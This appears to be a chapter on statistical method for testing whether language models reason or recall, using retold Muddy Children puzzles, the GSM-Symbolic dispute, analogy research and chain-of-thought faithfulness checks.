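Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 Muddy Children puzzles, but only 82 when the same 100 are retold with gymnasts. The new story may have caused the drop, but a badly chosen setting or luck could also explain it. A tester can avoid most bad settings by running every rung in the same way, and can then calculate how likely a gap this large would be by luck alone.

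### Before the first run

The tester should first write down which rungs to compare, which statistical test to use, and when to leave out a model or a puzzle. Otherwise they may be tempted to try several analyses and report the most striking one. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which tested models on rewritten school-maths questions, shows how much a single choice can matter. Grok 3's accuracy fell by 1.1%, which could easily be chance, when the rewrites were not filtered, and by 14.0% at the strictest of several filter levels.

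Exclusion rules need particular care because they can create a drop by themselves. If the tester keeps only the puzzles that a model solved in the children's version, even a model with an 80% chance of solving each puzzle in either version will appear to fall from 100% to about 80% in the gymnasts' version.

The same thing happens more mildly when a tester keeps only the models that did well on the seed problem, since some of them were lucky. To avoid this, the tester can use one run of the seed problem to choose the models and a second run for the comparison. It also helps to publish the scores of the models left out, as Gabay and colleagues did.

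### Running the rungs

Every rung should use the same instances, instructions, worked example, thinking setting and temperature (which controls how random a model's choice of words is). If any of these differ between rungs, the tester can't tell whether the variant or that difference caused a drop. Gabay and colleagues ran the GPT-5 models at temperature 1, because the provider's interface required it, and the others at 0. This doesn't affect comparisons between rungs for one model, but a difference between a GPT-5 model and another model could partly reflect the temperature.

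The prompt should let the model reason before it answers. Otherwise the model may fail even the seed problem, and then its score can't drop on the higher rungs.

The output limit must be high enough for the top, hardest rung, where models may write far more than on the seed problem. If the limit cuts off 10% of answers on the top rung and none on the bottom one, it may account for up to 10 percentage points of the drop. The tester can run a small pilot on the top rung to see how long the answers get, but should still report the share cut off on each rung.

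Each puzzle also needs several attempts, because a model can solve it once and fail it the next time. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates the benefit of repetition when a model's chances of solving the questions are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Compared with one attempt per question, two cut the variance of the overall score by a third, and four cut it by half. More attempts can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are on the test.

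Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to save computation. Suppose a model can answer only "Yes" or "No", and gives the right answer 55% of the time on the seed puzzle and 45% of the time on the variant. Repeated attempts will show a ten-point difference. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so its accuracy falls from 100% on the seed puzzle to 0% on the variant.

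### Scoring the answers

The solver program should supply the correct answers, because a person who writes the answer key by hand may apply the familiar counting rule where it doesn't hold and mark correct deductions as errors.

The tester should report how often the model answered "Yes", "No" and "I don't know", and how often it gave no readable answer. The tester should also report, next to the accuracy, the score for always giving the most common answer. In Gabay and colleagues' grid, without solving any puzzles, a model would score five points higher in the asymmetric setting than in the symmetric one if it always said "Yes", and five points lower if it always said "No".

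### A paired comparison

Because both rungs use the same 100 instances, the tester can look at each pair of answers. Here is one way the scores of 90 and 82 could arise:

| | Gymnasts right | Gymnasts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Children right | 78 | 12 |
| Children wrong | 4 | 6 |

The model got the same result on both versions of 84 puzzles, and these say nothing about which version is harder. The exact McNemar test uses only the other 16. If the story made no difference, each of those would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, like a coin toss. The chance of four or fewer heads in 16 tosses is

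(1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820) / 65,536 ≈ 0.038.

An equally lopsided split in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the tester doubles the probability to get p ≈ 0.08. Luck alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 13. The eight-point drop is not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, though it may still be real.

Now suppose the tester runs 200 pairs and every count doubles. The model solves 180 puzzles about children and 164 about gymnasts. In 24 pairs it solves only the children version, and in 8 it solves only the gymnast version. The drop is still eight percentage points, but p is now about 0.007, so luck is a poor explanation.

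If the model had instead lost eight of the first 100 puzzles and gained none, its scores would still have been 90 and 82, but p would have been 0.008. Testers should therefore publish the number of puzzles lost and the number gained.

With so few puzzles, the version of the test matters too. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common approximation. With b losses and c gains, it calculates

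χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

For 12 losses and 4 gains this is 49/16, or about 3.06, and p is again about 0.08. Some versions leave out the "− 1", which gives 64/16 = 4 and a p of 0.046, so the same data would count as significant. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn more generally that the usual error bars are too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The exact test avoids the problem and takes one line of code.

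If the model attempts each puzzle several times, the scores are fractions and the McNemar test no longer applies. The tester can instead average the scores for each puzzle on each of the two rungs. A program then decides at random, for each puzzle, whether to swap the two averages, and repeats this shuffle thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the gap between the rungs is at least as large as the one observed. With one attempt per puzzle, this gives the same answer as the exact McNemar test, apart from a little random error.

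### How many pairs a test needs

A tester can estimate in advance how small a drop the experiment could detect. *PolyRoute* (2026) gives an approximate formula for paired tests. If the two results differ on a share d of n items, the smallest difference that the test will detect 80% of the time is about

3.42 √(d/n)

at a significance threshold of 0.01. For a threshold of 0.05, the 3.42 becomes 2.80. In the example, 16 of the 100 pairs differed, so d is 0.16. With 100 pairs the smallest detectable drop is about 11 points, with 200 it is about 8, and with 500 it is about 5. The first experiment above was therefore too small for the drop it was looking for.

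When everyone can see everyone else, n children give n² pivotal questions with an "at least" announcement, so a tester can increase the number of questions from 100 to 225 by using fifteen children instead of the usual ten. Retelling the same 100 instances in more stories also produces more answers, but they are less useful.

### Puzzles that share an instance, and many tests at once

Suppose the tester retells each of the 100 instances in four new stories, and the model does the same on each story, losing the same 12 instances and gaining the same 4. Counting every answer separately gives 48 losses and 16 gains, and p falls from 0.08 to below 0.001. But the last three stories add no information about how the model would do on other instances.

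Real answers won't match so perfectly, but versions of one instance do tend to succeed or fail together. On an existing reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large once the calculation allowed for questions that shared a passage. On a ladder, the tester should average each instance over its stories and then compare the averages, so that 100 instances count as 100 observations. Gabay and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for the differences between classic and new stories but don't name the statistical test, so readers can't tell whether it allowed for stories that shared an instance.

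Testing several models on several rungs also raises the chance of a false positive. If four models each attempt the seed problem and three higher rungs, comparing each higher rung with the seed takes 12 tests. If no rung has any effect and the tests are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05.

Holm's correction deals with this by making the threshold stricter. The tester sorts the 12 p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/12, the next below 0.05/11, and so on. Once a p-value fails, it and all those after it count as not significant. With hundreds of tests, the correction becomes very strict. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) made 408 comparisons and used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which allows some false findings but limits their expected share among the results declared significant.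 A tester who names one main comparison in advance needs no correction for it.

### GSM-Symbolic

A dispute about school maths shows what happens when researchers settle these matters only after publication. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school-maths problems, into templates. In one original question, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, then gets a tube of bouncy balls that brings the total to 62 toys, so there are 14 balls. The template replaces the names and numbers with variables and sets conditions that keep the answer sensible. The researchers generated 50 new questions from each template, which made 50 sets of 100.

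The researchers tested 25 models. Phi-2 scored 53% on the originals and an average of 41.4% on the 50 new sets, Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%, and GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was more than one standard deviation from the average on the new sets, usually above it. Scores also varied between the new sets. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst sets differed by about 15 points. Changing only the names affected scores much less than changing the numbers.

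Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had been in the models' training data. They also hypothesised that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate steps from their training data.

### The objections and the reply

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) first argued that the variation in scores should not have been surprising. A model that understands every question can still make arithmetic mistakes, and if it gets each question right with probability p, its score out of 100 will have a variance of 100p(1 − p) across question sets. The models' scores varied somewhat less than this.

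They then ran a separate significance test for each of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the new questions, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. They also tested seven models together, taking one from each family because related models tend to behave alike. The p-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest, which they call weak evidence of an overall drop.

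Their third objection was that the new questions were harder. In the toy template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so it can't produce the original question, which has 62 toys and 14 balls. They measured how often two models made mistakes when adding numbers of different lengths, and estimated from this that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That difference of 4.5 points is most of the 5.9 points the model lost overall, though it comes from a single template. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference was less than one point.

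Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They had used a statistical test that compares the 50 new scores with the original score and treats the original as exact. By that test, most of the drops were significant. They accept that the results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a student who has mastered school maths but knows no higher maths will always score ten on an exam with ten questions of each kind, so it would be odd to model that student as tossing a coin for each question. Similarly, someone who truly understands a question should get it right whatever names it contains, and the paper shows that Gemma 2 9B does not.

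The student example is a fair criticism of the coin-toss model, but it doesn't show that the original test is reliable. Phi-3.5-mini's score varied between sets with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and the original questions are one such set. The model scored 88% on them, 1.7 standard deviations above its average. A randomly chosen set would be that far from the average about 8% of the time. Phi-2's score on the original questions was 3.3 standard deviations from its average, which is very unlikely to be luck.

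A model that solves a question but sometimes fails a renamed version isn't a perfect reasoner, but a careless reasoner would also make such errors. To show that the familiar version helps, researchers also need to count the questions that went from wrong to right after renaming, as in the McNemar test.

Their answer on arithmetic is stronger. They checked the equations in Gemma 2 9B's written solutions and found 98.9% correct on the original questions and 98.3% on the new ones. If a question takes four calculations and any mistake makes the final answer wrong, that difference would lower the model's score by about two points, but the score fell by eight.

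The researchers also added irrelevant remarks to questions, such as a note that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and many models subtracted those five. Every model did significantly worse on these questions than on the originals, a result that easily passed the critics' tests.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the 25 models again, all open-weight. Their analysis allows some templates to be harder than others. For each model, it assumes that

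log(P / (1 − P)) = a + u + bV,

where P is the chance of a correct answer, a is the model's general level, and u is an adjustment for the template. V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, so a negative b means that the new versions are harder. To see how far b could vary by luck, the researchers drew 100 templates at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated it. They did this 2,000 times. Each draw kept all 51 questions from a template together, so 50 versions of one question never counted as 50 independent questions.

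Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop when tested singly:

| Model | Original | New versions | p | Still significant after allowing for number size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | <0.001 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.013 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.024 | Yes |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.025 | No |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.026 | Yes |
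| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.030 | No |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.042 | Yes |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.043 | No |

After Holm's correction for 20 tests, only Phi-2's drop remains significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction gives the same result.

The choice of method also mattered here. The researchers first used a quicker calculation, then switched methods partly because reviewers asked for more checks. The two methods gave different significance results in 14 of the study's 132 cases.

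Some of the new scores differ greatly from the 2024 scores. Llama 3 8B rose from 61% to 74.6% in the original study but fell from 55% to 47.4% in the re-evaluation. Długosz and colleagues suspect changed model versions and small differences in the prompts. Another possible cause is an apparent copying error in the original table, where Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version have exactly the same average and spread on the new questions, as do the two models in each of four Gemma pairs. Two of the four significant differences that Ivanova and colleagues found, for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, depend on these duplicated figures. In the re-evaluation, Gemma 7B lost only 0.3 points.

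### What might have caused the drops

Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers. One version of the toy question has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in total. A Mistral model was right to add the first three numbers, but it got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total from 158 and answered that the problem was impossible.

To measure the effect, the researchers added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, which gives about 5.1 for the original toy question and 7.4 for this version. When they included this sum in the analysis, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. But number size may not explain all four drops. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds of a correct answer on a new version were 0.33 times the odds on an original, and allowing for number size raised this ratio to 0.59. For Gemma 2B,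 the ratio rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, so most of the drop remained but was too uncertain to count as significant.

The researchers also tested the eight models with four other prompt formats. They kept the same eight solved examples but rewrote the solutions in plain language or as Python code, with or without headings for the given facts and the goal. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant in any of the four formats.

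Phi-2, the clearest case, still lost 17 points when its examples were in plain language with headings. But when it wrote Python code in the shorter format and the computer did the arithmetic, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the new versions. Phi-2's drop, the only one to remain significant after correction for multiple tests, was therefore probably due mostly to arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learnt from training data, though they can't rule out extreme sensitivity to format.

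The disappearance of the other drops is harder to interpret. Gemma 2 9B's drop was significant with the standard prompt (7.9 points) but not with the plain-language one (5.5 points), though the two drops are similar in size. Some shrinkage was likely because the researchers chose these eight models for their large drops, and a large drop is often partly luck. Phi-3.5-mini's gap closed mainly because its score on the original questions fell from 87% to 73%, while its score on the new ones fell from 79.4% to 72.8%. The standard prompt may have helped it recall the published questions, or 87% may have been a lucky score. Llama 3 8B did so badly with the plain-language examples, often returning nothing, that its score had little room to drop further on the new questions.

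Długosz and colleagues conclude that the original claim about reasoning was premature and that different models fail for different reasons. Their evidence supports both points for the models they tested, which are now old and have at most 27 billion parameters. But it doesn't rule out a real drop. Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the new questions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Every model was tested on the same 100 original questions, so most could have scored higher on those because the numbers happened to be easier, but a small real drop would produce the same pattern.

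Testing whether the drop is real would take more original questions rather than more new versions of each one. The study has 5,000 new questions but only 100 originals, and a typical model's score varies by about three points from one set of 100 to the next. With 1,000 originals turned into templates, which GSM8K's 1,319 test questions would allow, that variation would shrink to about one point, and a three-point drop would usually be detectable.

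## What a drop or a flat result says about how the model solved the problem

Even when a tester has ruled out luck, faulty questions and a tight output limit, a pattern of scores usually fits more than one explanation. One further test can often narrow them down:

| Result | Possible explanations | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| High scores on every rung | The model derives each answer from the facts. Or it recognises the seed problem each time, or has trained on similar variants. | Keep the familiar wording but change a detail that alters the answer, such as adding a mirror |
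| Drop when the names change | The model no longer recognises the problem. Or the old names carried useful meaning, or the new ones are harder to process. | Rename an unpublished problem in the same way and measure that drop |
| Drop when the story changes | The model doesn't recognise the seed problem. Or it does, but can't match up the parts. | Tell the model which famous puzzle the story resembles |
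| Drop only when the structure changes | The remembered rule no longer works. Or the puzzle takes more work. | Compare small puzzles with the same number of rounds, some where the rule works and some where it fails |
| Old answer to a changed question | The model recalls the answer. Or an ordinary mistake happens to match it. | Retell the changed question in a new setting and count how often the old answer still appears |

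### High scores on every rung

A model that scores high on every rung may be recognising the puzzle each time, so high scores don't prove that it reasons from the instance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost as well on the gymnasts as on the children, and Gabay and colleagues report that its reasoning often identified the task as a variant of a classic puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised several planning domains even when every name was a random string.

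Training on variants could also keep the scores level. Nwadike and colleagues separate three ways of reaching a correct answer:

- Memorisation is the near-exact retrieval of text the model has seen. It typically survives only small changes of wording.
- Comprehension uses learned associations, which survive paraphrase and minor changes.
- Reasoning is a search through intermediate concepts, in which the results so far determine both the next step and when to stop.

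A model that has seen thousands of puzzles about people who don't know their own status might handle the gymnasts by comprehension alone.

The part of the definition about when to stop suggests comparing puzzles that take different numbers of rounds. If the father says "at least one", two muddy children need two rounds and nine need nine. A solver that eliminates worlds round by round has much more to do in the longer puzzle, whereas the counting rule takes one subtraction in both. The tester can cap the model's written reasoning at several lengths and record the accuracy at each, which Nwadike and colleagues call an anytime profile. If nine-round puzzles need no more written reasoning than two-round ones, the model is probably using the rule. If they need more, that is weaker evidence of elimination, because the longer puzzle also has a longer prompt, and a model may apply the rule and then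 check it round by round.

### How people recognise a familiar problem

Gabay and colleagues describe reduction as a strategy that people use too, and cite the psychologist Dedre Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983). Gentner argues that an analogy carries relations from one subject to another and leaves most attributes behind. When someone compares an atom to the solar system, the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electrons to the planets. The relation "revolves around" carries over, but the sun's yellow colour, an attribute, doesn't.

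Some relations also don't carry over. The sun is both heavier and hotter than the planets, but only "heavier" carries over to the nucleus. Gentner explains this with the systematicity principle: people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system. Mass belongs to a system with force, distance and motion, while heat doesn't.

In Muddy Children, the mud is an attribute and can be removed. The relations that matter are that each child sees every face but their own, that everyone knows this, and that silence therefore rules out possibilities. These relations are connected, so changing who sees whom also changes which possibilities the silence rules out.

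Psychologists have measured how often people make such a connection unprompted. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a problem about a doctor who must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Strong rays would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weak ones wouldn't affect the tumour. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions so that they meet there.

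Some students had first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads would explode under a large force but not under a small group, so he splits up his army and the groups arrive by different roads at the same time. These are the shares of students who proposed the matching solution for the tumour:

| What the students received | Students | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
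| The story and a hint to use it | 47 | 76% |
| The story, learnt along with two unrelated ones, and no hint | 15 | 20% |
| The same three stories and a hint | 12 | 92% |
| The story alone, before a hint | 37 | 43% |
| The same 37 students, after a hint | 37 | 76% in total |

The students who learnt three stories remembered the one about the general equally well with and without the hint. Without it, most didn't notice that the story was relevant. Even the 20% may be too high, because two of the three successful students gave only partial solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories.

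These groups are small, but later work supports the result. In the 1980 experiments and a further set from 1983, summarised by Pedone (2001), about 10% of people found the solution without a story, about 30% found it unprompted after reading one, and roughly another 50% found it after a hint. Bauernschmidt replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

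The similarities people notice are often surface ones. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes a study in which participants had to argue a case by drawing an analogy. Each case matched a scene from a popular film they had seen. When the case also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film, compared with 30% when it didn't.

Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that if people do better with a hint than without one, then retrieving the earlier problem is an important step that they have trouble making on their own. A tester can make the same comparison with a language model by adding "This is the Muddy Children puzzle in another setting" to the gymnast prompt. If the score returns to its level on the seed problem, the model had learned the solution but didn't retrieve it without the hint. If the score stays low, the model has trouble matching the parts of the two puzzles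 or following the new story.

The hint can also lead a model to fill in a condition missing from the story. In the version where the coach e-mails the results, nobody knows what the others have received, but a model given the name "Muddy Children" may answer as if everyone does. People should therefore check the story before the tester uses the hint. A control prompt that names an unrelated puzzle would show whether any hint makes the model more careful.

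### Is reduction a lesser thing than reasoning?

The main argument against reduction is that it fails when no known solution fits. In the three-child puzzle where Bob can't see Cath, the counting rule gives the wrong answer for Anne, while listing the possible worlds still gives the right one. A solver that knows only the counting rule can't find the right answer.

But listing possible worlds and striking them out is also a method that textbooks teach. In Gentner's theory, an analogy and a general law differ only in degree, because both apply a known structure to a new case, and the law has fewer concrete details to discard. By that account, a solver that eliminates worlds is also using a template, one that covers more puzzles.

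The narrow template can even be better. Thirty children have more than a billion combinations of muddy and clean, too many to list by hand, but if the children can all see one another, the counting rule gives the answer at once.

Defenders of reduction can argue that finding a correct mapping is itself an inference, and that people do it. The appeal to people is the weaker half, since most of the students needed a hint. Gick and Holyoak also mention an earlier study of river-crossing puzzles, which are closer to Muddy Children because they take many steps. There, solving one version didn't help people with another unless the experimenters explained how the parts corresponded. (A different study did find such a benefit with versions of the Tower of Hanoi.)

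People also carry over solutions that don't work. In another of the 1980 experiments, students first suggested how the general could take the fortress. Of the 24 who proposed sending small groups one after another down the same road, 42% later suggested spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with 14% of the others. This fails because the rays still harm the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. The students had to write down every idea, including ones they rejected, so some may not have believed it would work.

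The claim that mapping is an inference is stronger, but it depends on how the solver does the mapping. Gentner's 2025 review divides the use of an analogy into retrieving the old case, mapping it onto the new one and evaluating the result. Evaluation matters because an analogy can suggest something false. A solver has worked something out from the facts of the puzzle if it confirms that every child can see all the others before using the counting rule. If it skips this step, it will wrongly answer that children in front of a mirror should wait until round 2.

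Nwadike and colleagues' definition gives a similar answer. Under it, trying several known puzzles and stopping when one fits would count as a search, and so as reasoning, while instant recognition wouldn't. A tester therefore most needs to know whether the model checks that its remembered rule applies. Altered-answer variants and small puzzles with partial sight test this directly, whatever one calls reduction.

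### Written reasoning as evidence

Reading the model's working would be a simpler way to see which method it used. When Gabay and colleagues did this, the share of explanations that relied on reduction fell sharply on their top rung. They found formal terms instead, including references to Kripke models, the diagrams logicians use to represent possible worlds.

A model may use reduction while its text suggests reasoning from the instance, or the other way round. Formal terms in the text are also ambiguous evidence, because textbooks use them to explain this puzzle and the model could be reciting those explanations.

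People's accounts of their own thinking have the same weakness. Gick and Holyoak describe a 1931 experiment in which participants had to tie together two hanging strings. The experimenter brushed against one as if by accident and set it swinging. Many participants then thought of attaching a weight and using the string as a pendulum, but few reported using the hint.

Researchers test models in a similar way, by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. They also paraphrase the reasoning, cut it short or insert errors, and Nwadike and colleagues review experiments in which the answer could stay the same after such edits. They add that a longer or more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more transparent, citing a 2025 paper by Chen, Benton and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In the 2026 experiment by Liu, Zhao and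 colleagues on school maths, the largest model solved most of the paraphrased problems without writing any reasoning, so a model can do at least some of its work outside the text.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), however, argue that many of these tests are too strict. A hint can influence the answer through the written steps even if the model never mentions the hint. With other criteria or more attempts per question, the written reasoning can look much more faithful.

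Nwadike and colleagues conclude that testers should measure faithfulness (whether the written steps reflect what the model relied on) rather than assume it. Their test changes a step that ought to matter and checks whether the answer changes as it should. Suppose Anne's working for round 2 reads, "At least two children are muddy, and I see one, so I must be muddy." The tester changes "two" to "one" and lets the model continue. If the model relies on this text, it should now answer "I don't know". If it still answers "Yes", the text may have had little influence. But the model might also have used the prompt to correct the error, so the tester should read the continuation as well as score the answer.

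They also want evidence that the steps are correct, and grade claims about reasoning by how much of it a study provides:

| Level | What the study reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | Final answers only |
| 1 | Final answers and the model's written steps, without testing the steps |
| 2 | Final answers and a check of whether each step is correct |

For Level 2, they propose measuring both the average share of correct steps and the share of solutions with no errors. If one five-step solution is perfect and another has one wrong step, the first measure is 90% and the second is 50%. Muddy Children suits this check because the solver program can compare a claim such as "four worlds remain after round 1" with its own list of remaining worlds.

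Neither measure can detect recitation, because a model that repeats the textbook argument for three children word for word gets every step right, and its answer may well depend on those steps. Checking the steps is more useful on the variants, where the textbook argument no longer holds, because the first incorrect step may show that the model used that argument anyway.

Nwadike and colleagues also advise anyone who publishes a reasoning test to release a program that generates new instances, a fixed format for writing the steps, and a program that checks them. Studies that use the test should report the limits on length and tools.

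### Looking inside the model

If the text is unreliable, a tester can examine an open-weight model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from four families.

They first sorted questions into two groups. School maths counted as reasoning, and trivia counted as memory. For a mixed set of exam questions, GPT-4o scored each one from 0 to 1 according to how much reasoning it seemed to need, with 0.5 as the dividing line. The researchers then recorded the activations just before each model began to answer, and subtracted the average for memory questions from the average for reasoning questions:

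r = average activation (reasoning) − average activation (memory).

The result, r, is a direction in the model's activation space. The two groups of questions mostly separated along r, across subjects and in both English and Chinese. For the Llama model, a question's position along r correlated with GPT-4o's score at 0.84.

To test whether the direction affects answers, the researchers added a multiple of r to the activations while the models worked. Pushing towards the reasoning side raised scores by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points on the original school maths questions, and by 0.9 to 15.5 points on the exam questions that GPT-4o had labelled as reasoning. Pushing the other way generally helped with the memory questions. They chose the size of the push on separate questions, but they had to know each question's label to decide which way to push.

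Hong and colleagues also compared GSM8K with its GSM-Symbolic variants. Pushing the models away from the reasoning side hurt scores on the variants more than on the originals, and a small push slightly improved scores on the originals. They suggest that the models had seen the original questions and partly answered them from memory. Another possible explanation is that the variants contain larger numbers, and any disturbance might do more harm to harder arithmetic. Testing a push of the same size in a random direction would help separate the two explanations.

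A deeper problem is that the labels describe the questions, while a ladder is meant to test how the model answered them. Muddy Children looks like a reasoning question even to a model that has memorized the answer, so its position along r may show only what kind of question it is.

In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (August 2026), Nabi looked for a similar direction in Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, using 200 maths problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. A single direction sorted them with 99.75% accuracy, but a simple classifier given only which words each question contained was right 96% of the time. The direction may therefore largely reflect the difference in vocabulary between maths and trivia. Vocabulary also changes by design on a ladder, so a shift along such a direction would be hard to interpret there.

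Nabi also compared the model with a version trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The two versions' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A new direction fitted to the trained version still sorted the questions with 99.5% accuracy, so the distinction was still present, but the old direction no longer captured it well. A tester therefore can't assume that a direction found in one version of a model will work in the next. Nabi didn't alter any activations and makes no claim about what causes the answers.

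In a better experiment, a tester would write 400 new logic puzzles that use the same words and require the same method, train an open-weight model on the answers to a random half, and look for a direction that separates the trained puzzles from the rest. Any difference would have to come from the training. The tester could then see which side each rung of a ladder falls on, though a direction learnt from deliberate training might not capture how a model recalls a puzzle from ordinary web text.

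### How far the result generalises

A drop that persists through all these tests shows that particular models relied on the familiar form of particular problems, but not that language models in general can't reason. The models that did badly with partial sight date from 2025, and the puzzle combined an unfamiliar rule with a table of a hundred digits.

A model that can derive new results may still answer a familiar puzzle from memory. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that by autumn 2026, models were proving theorems that had no known proof to recall. But Claude Opus 4.6 did far worse on riddles after a small edit removed the trick than it did on the originals.
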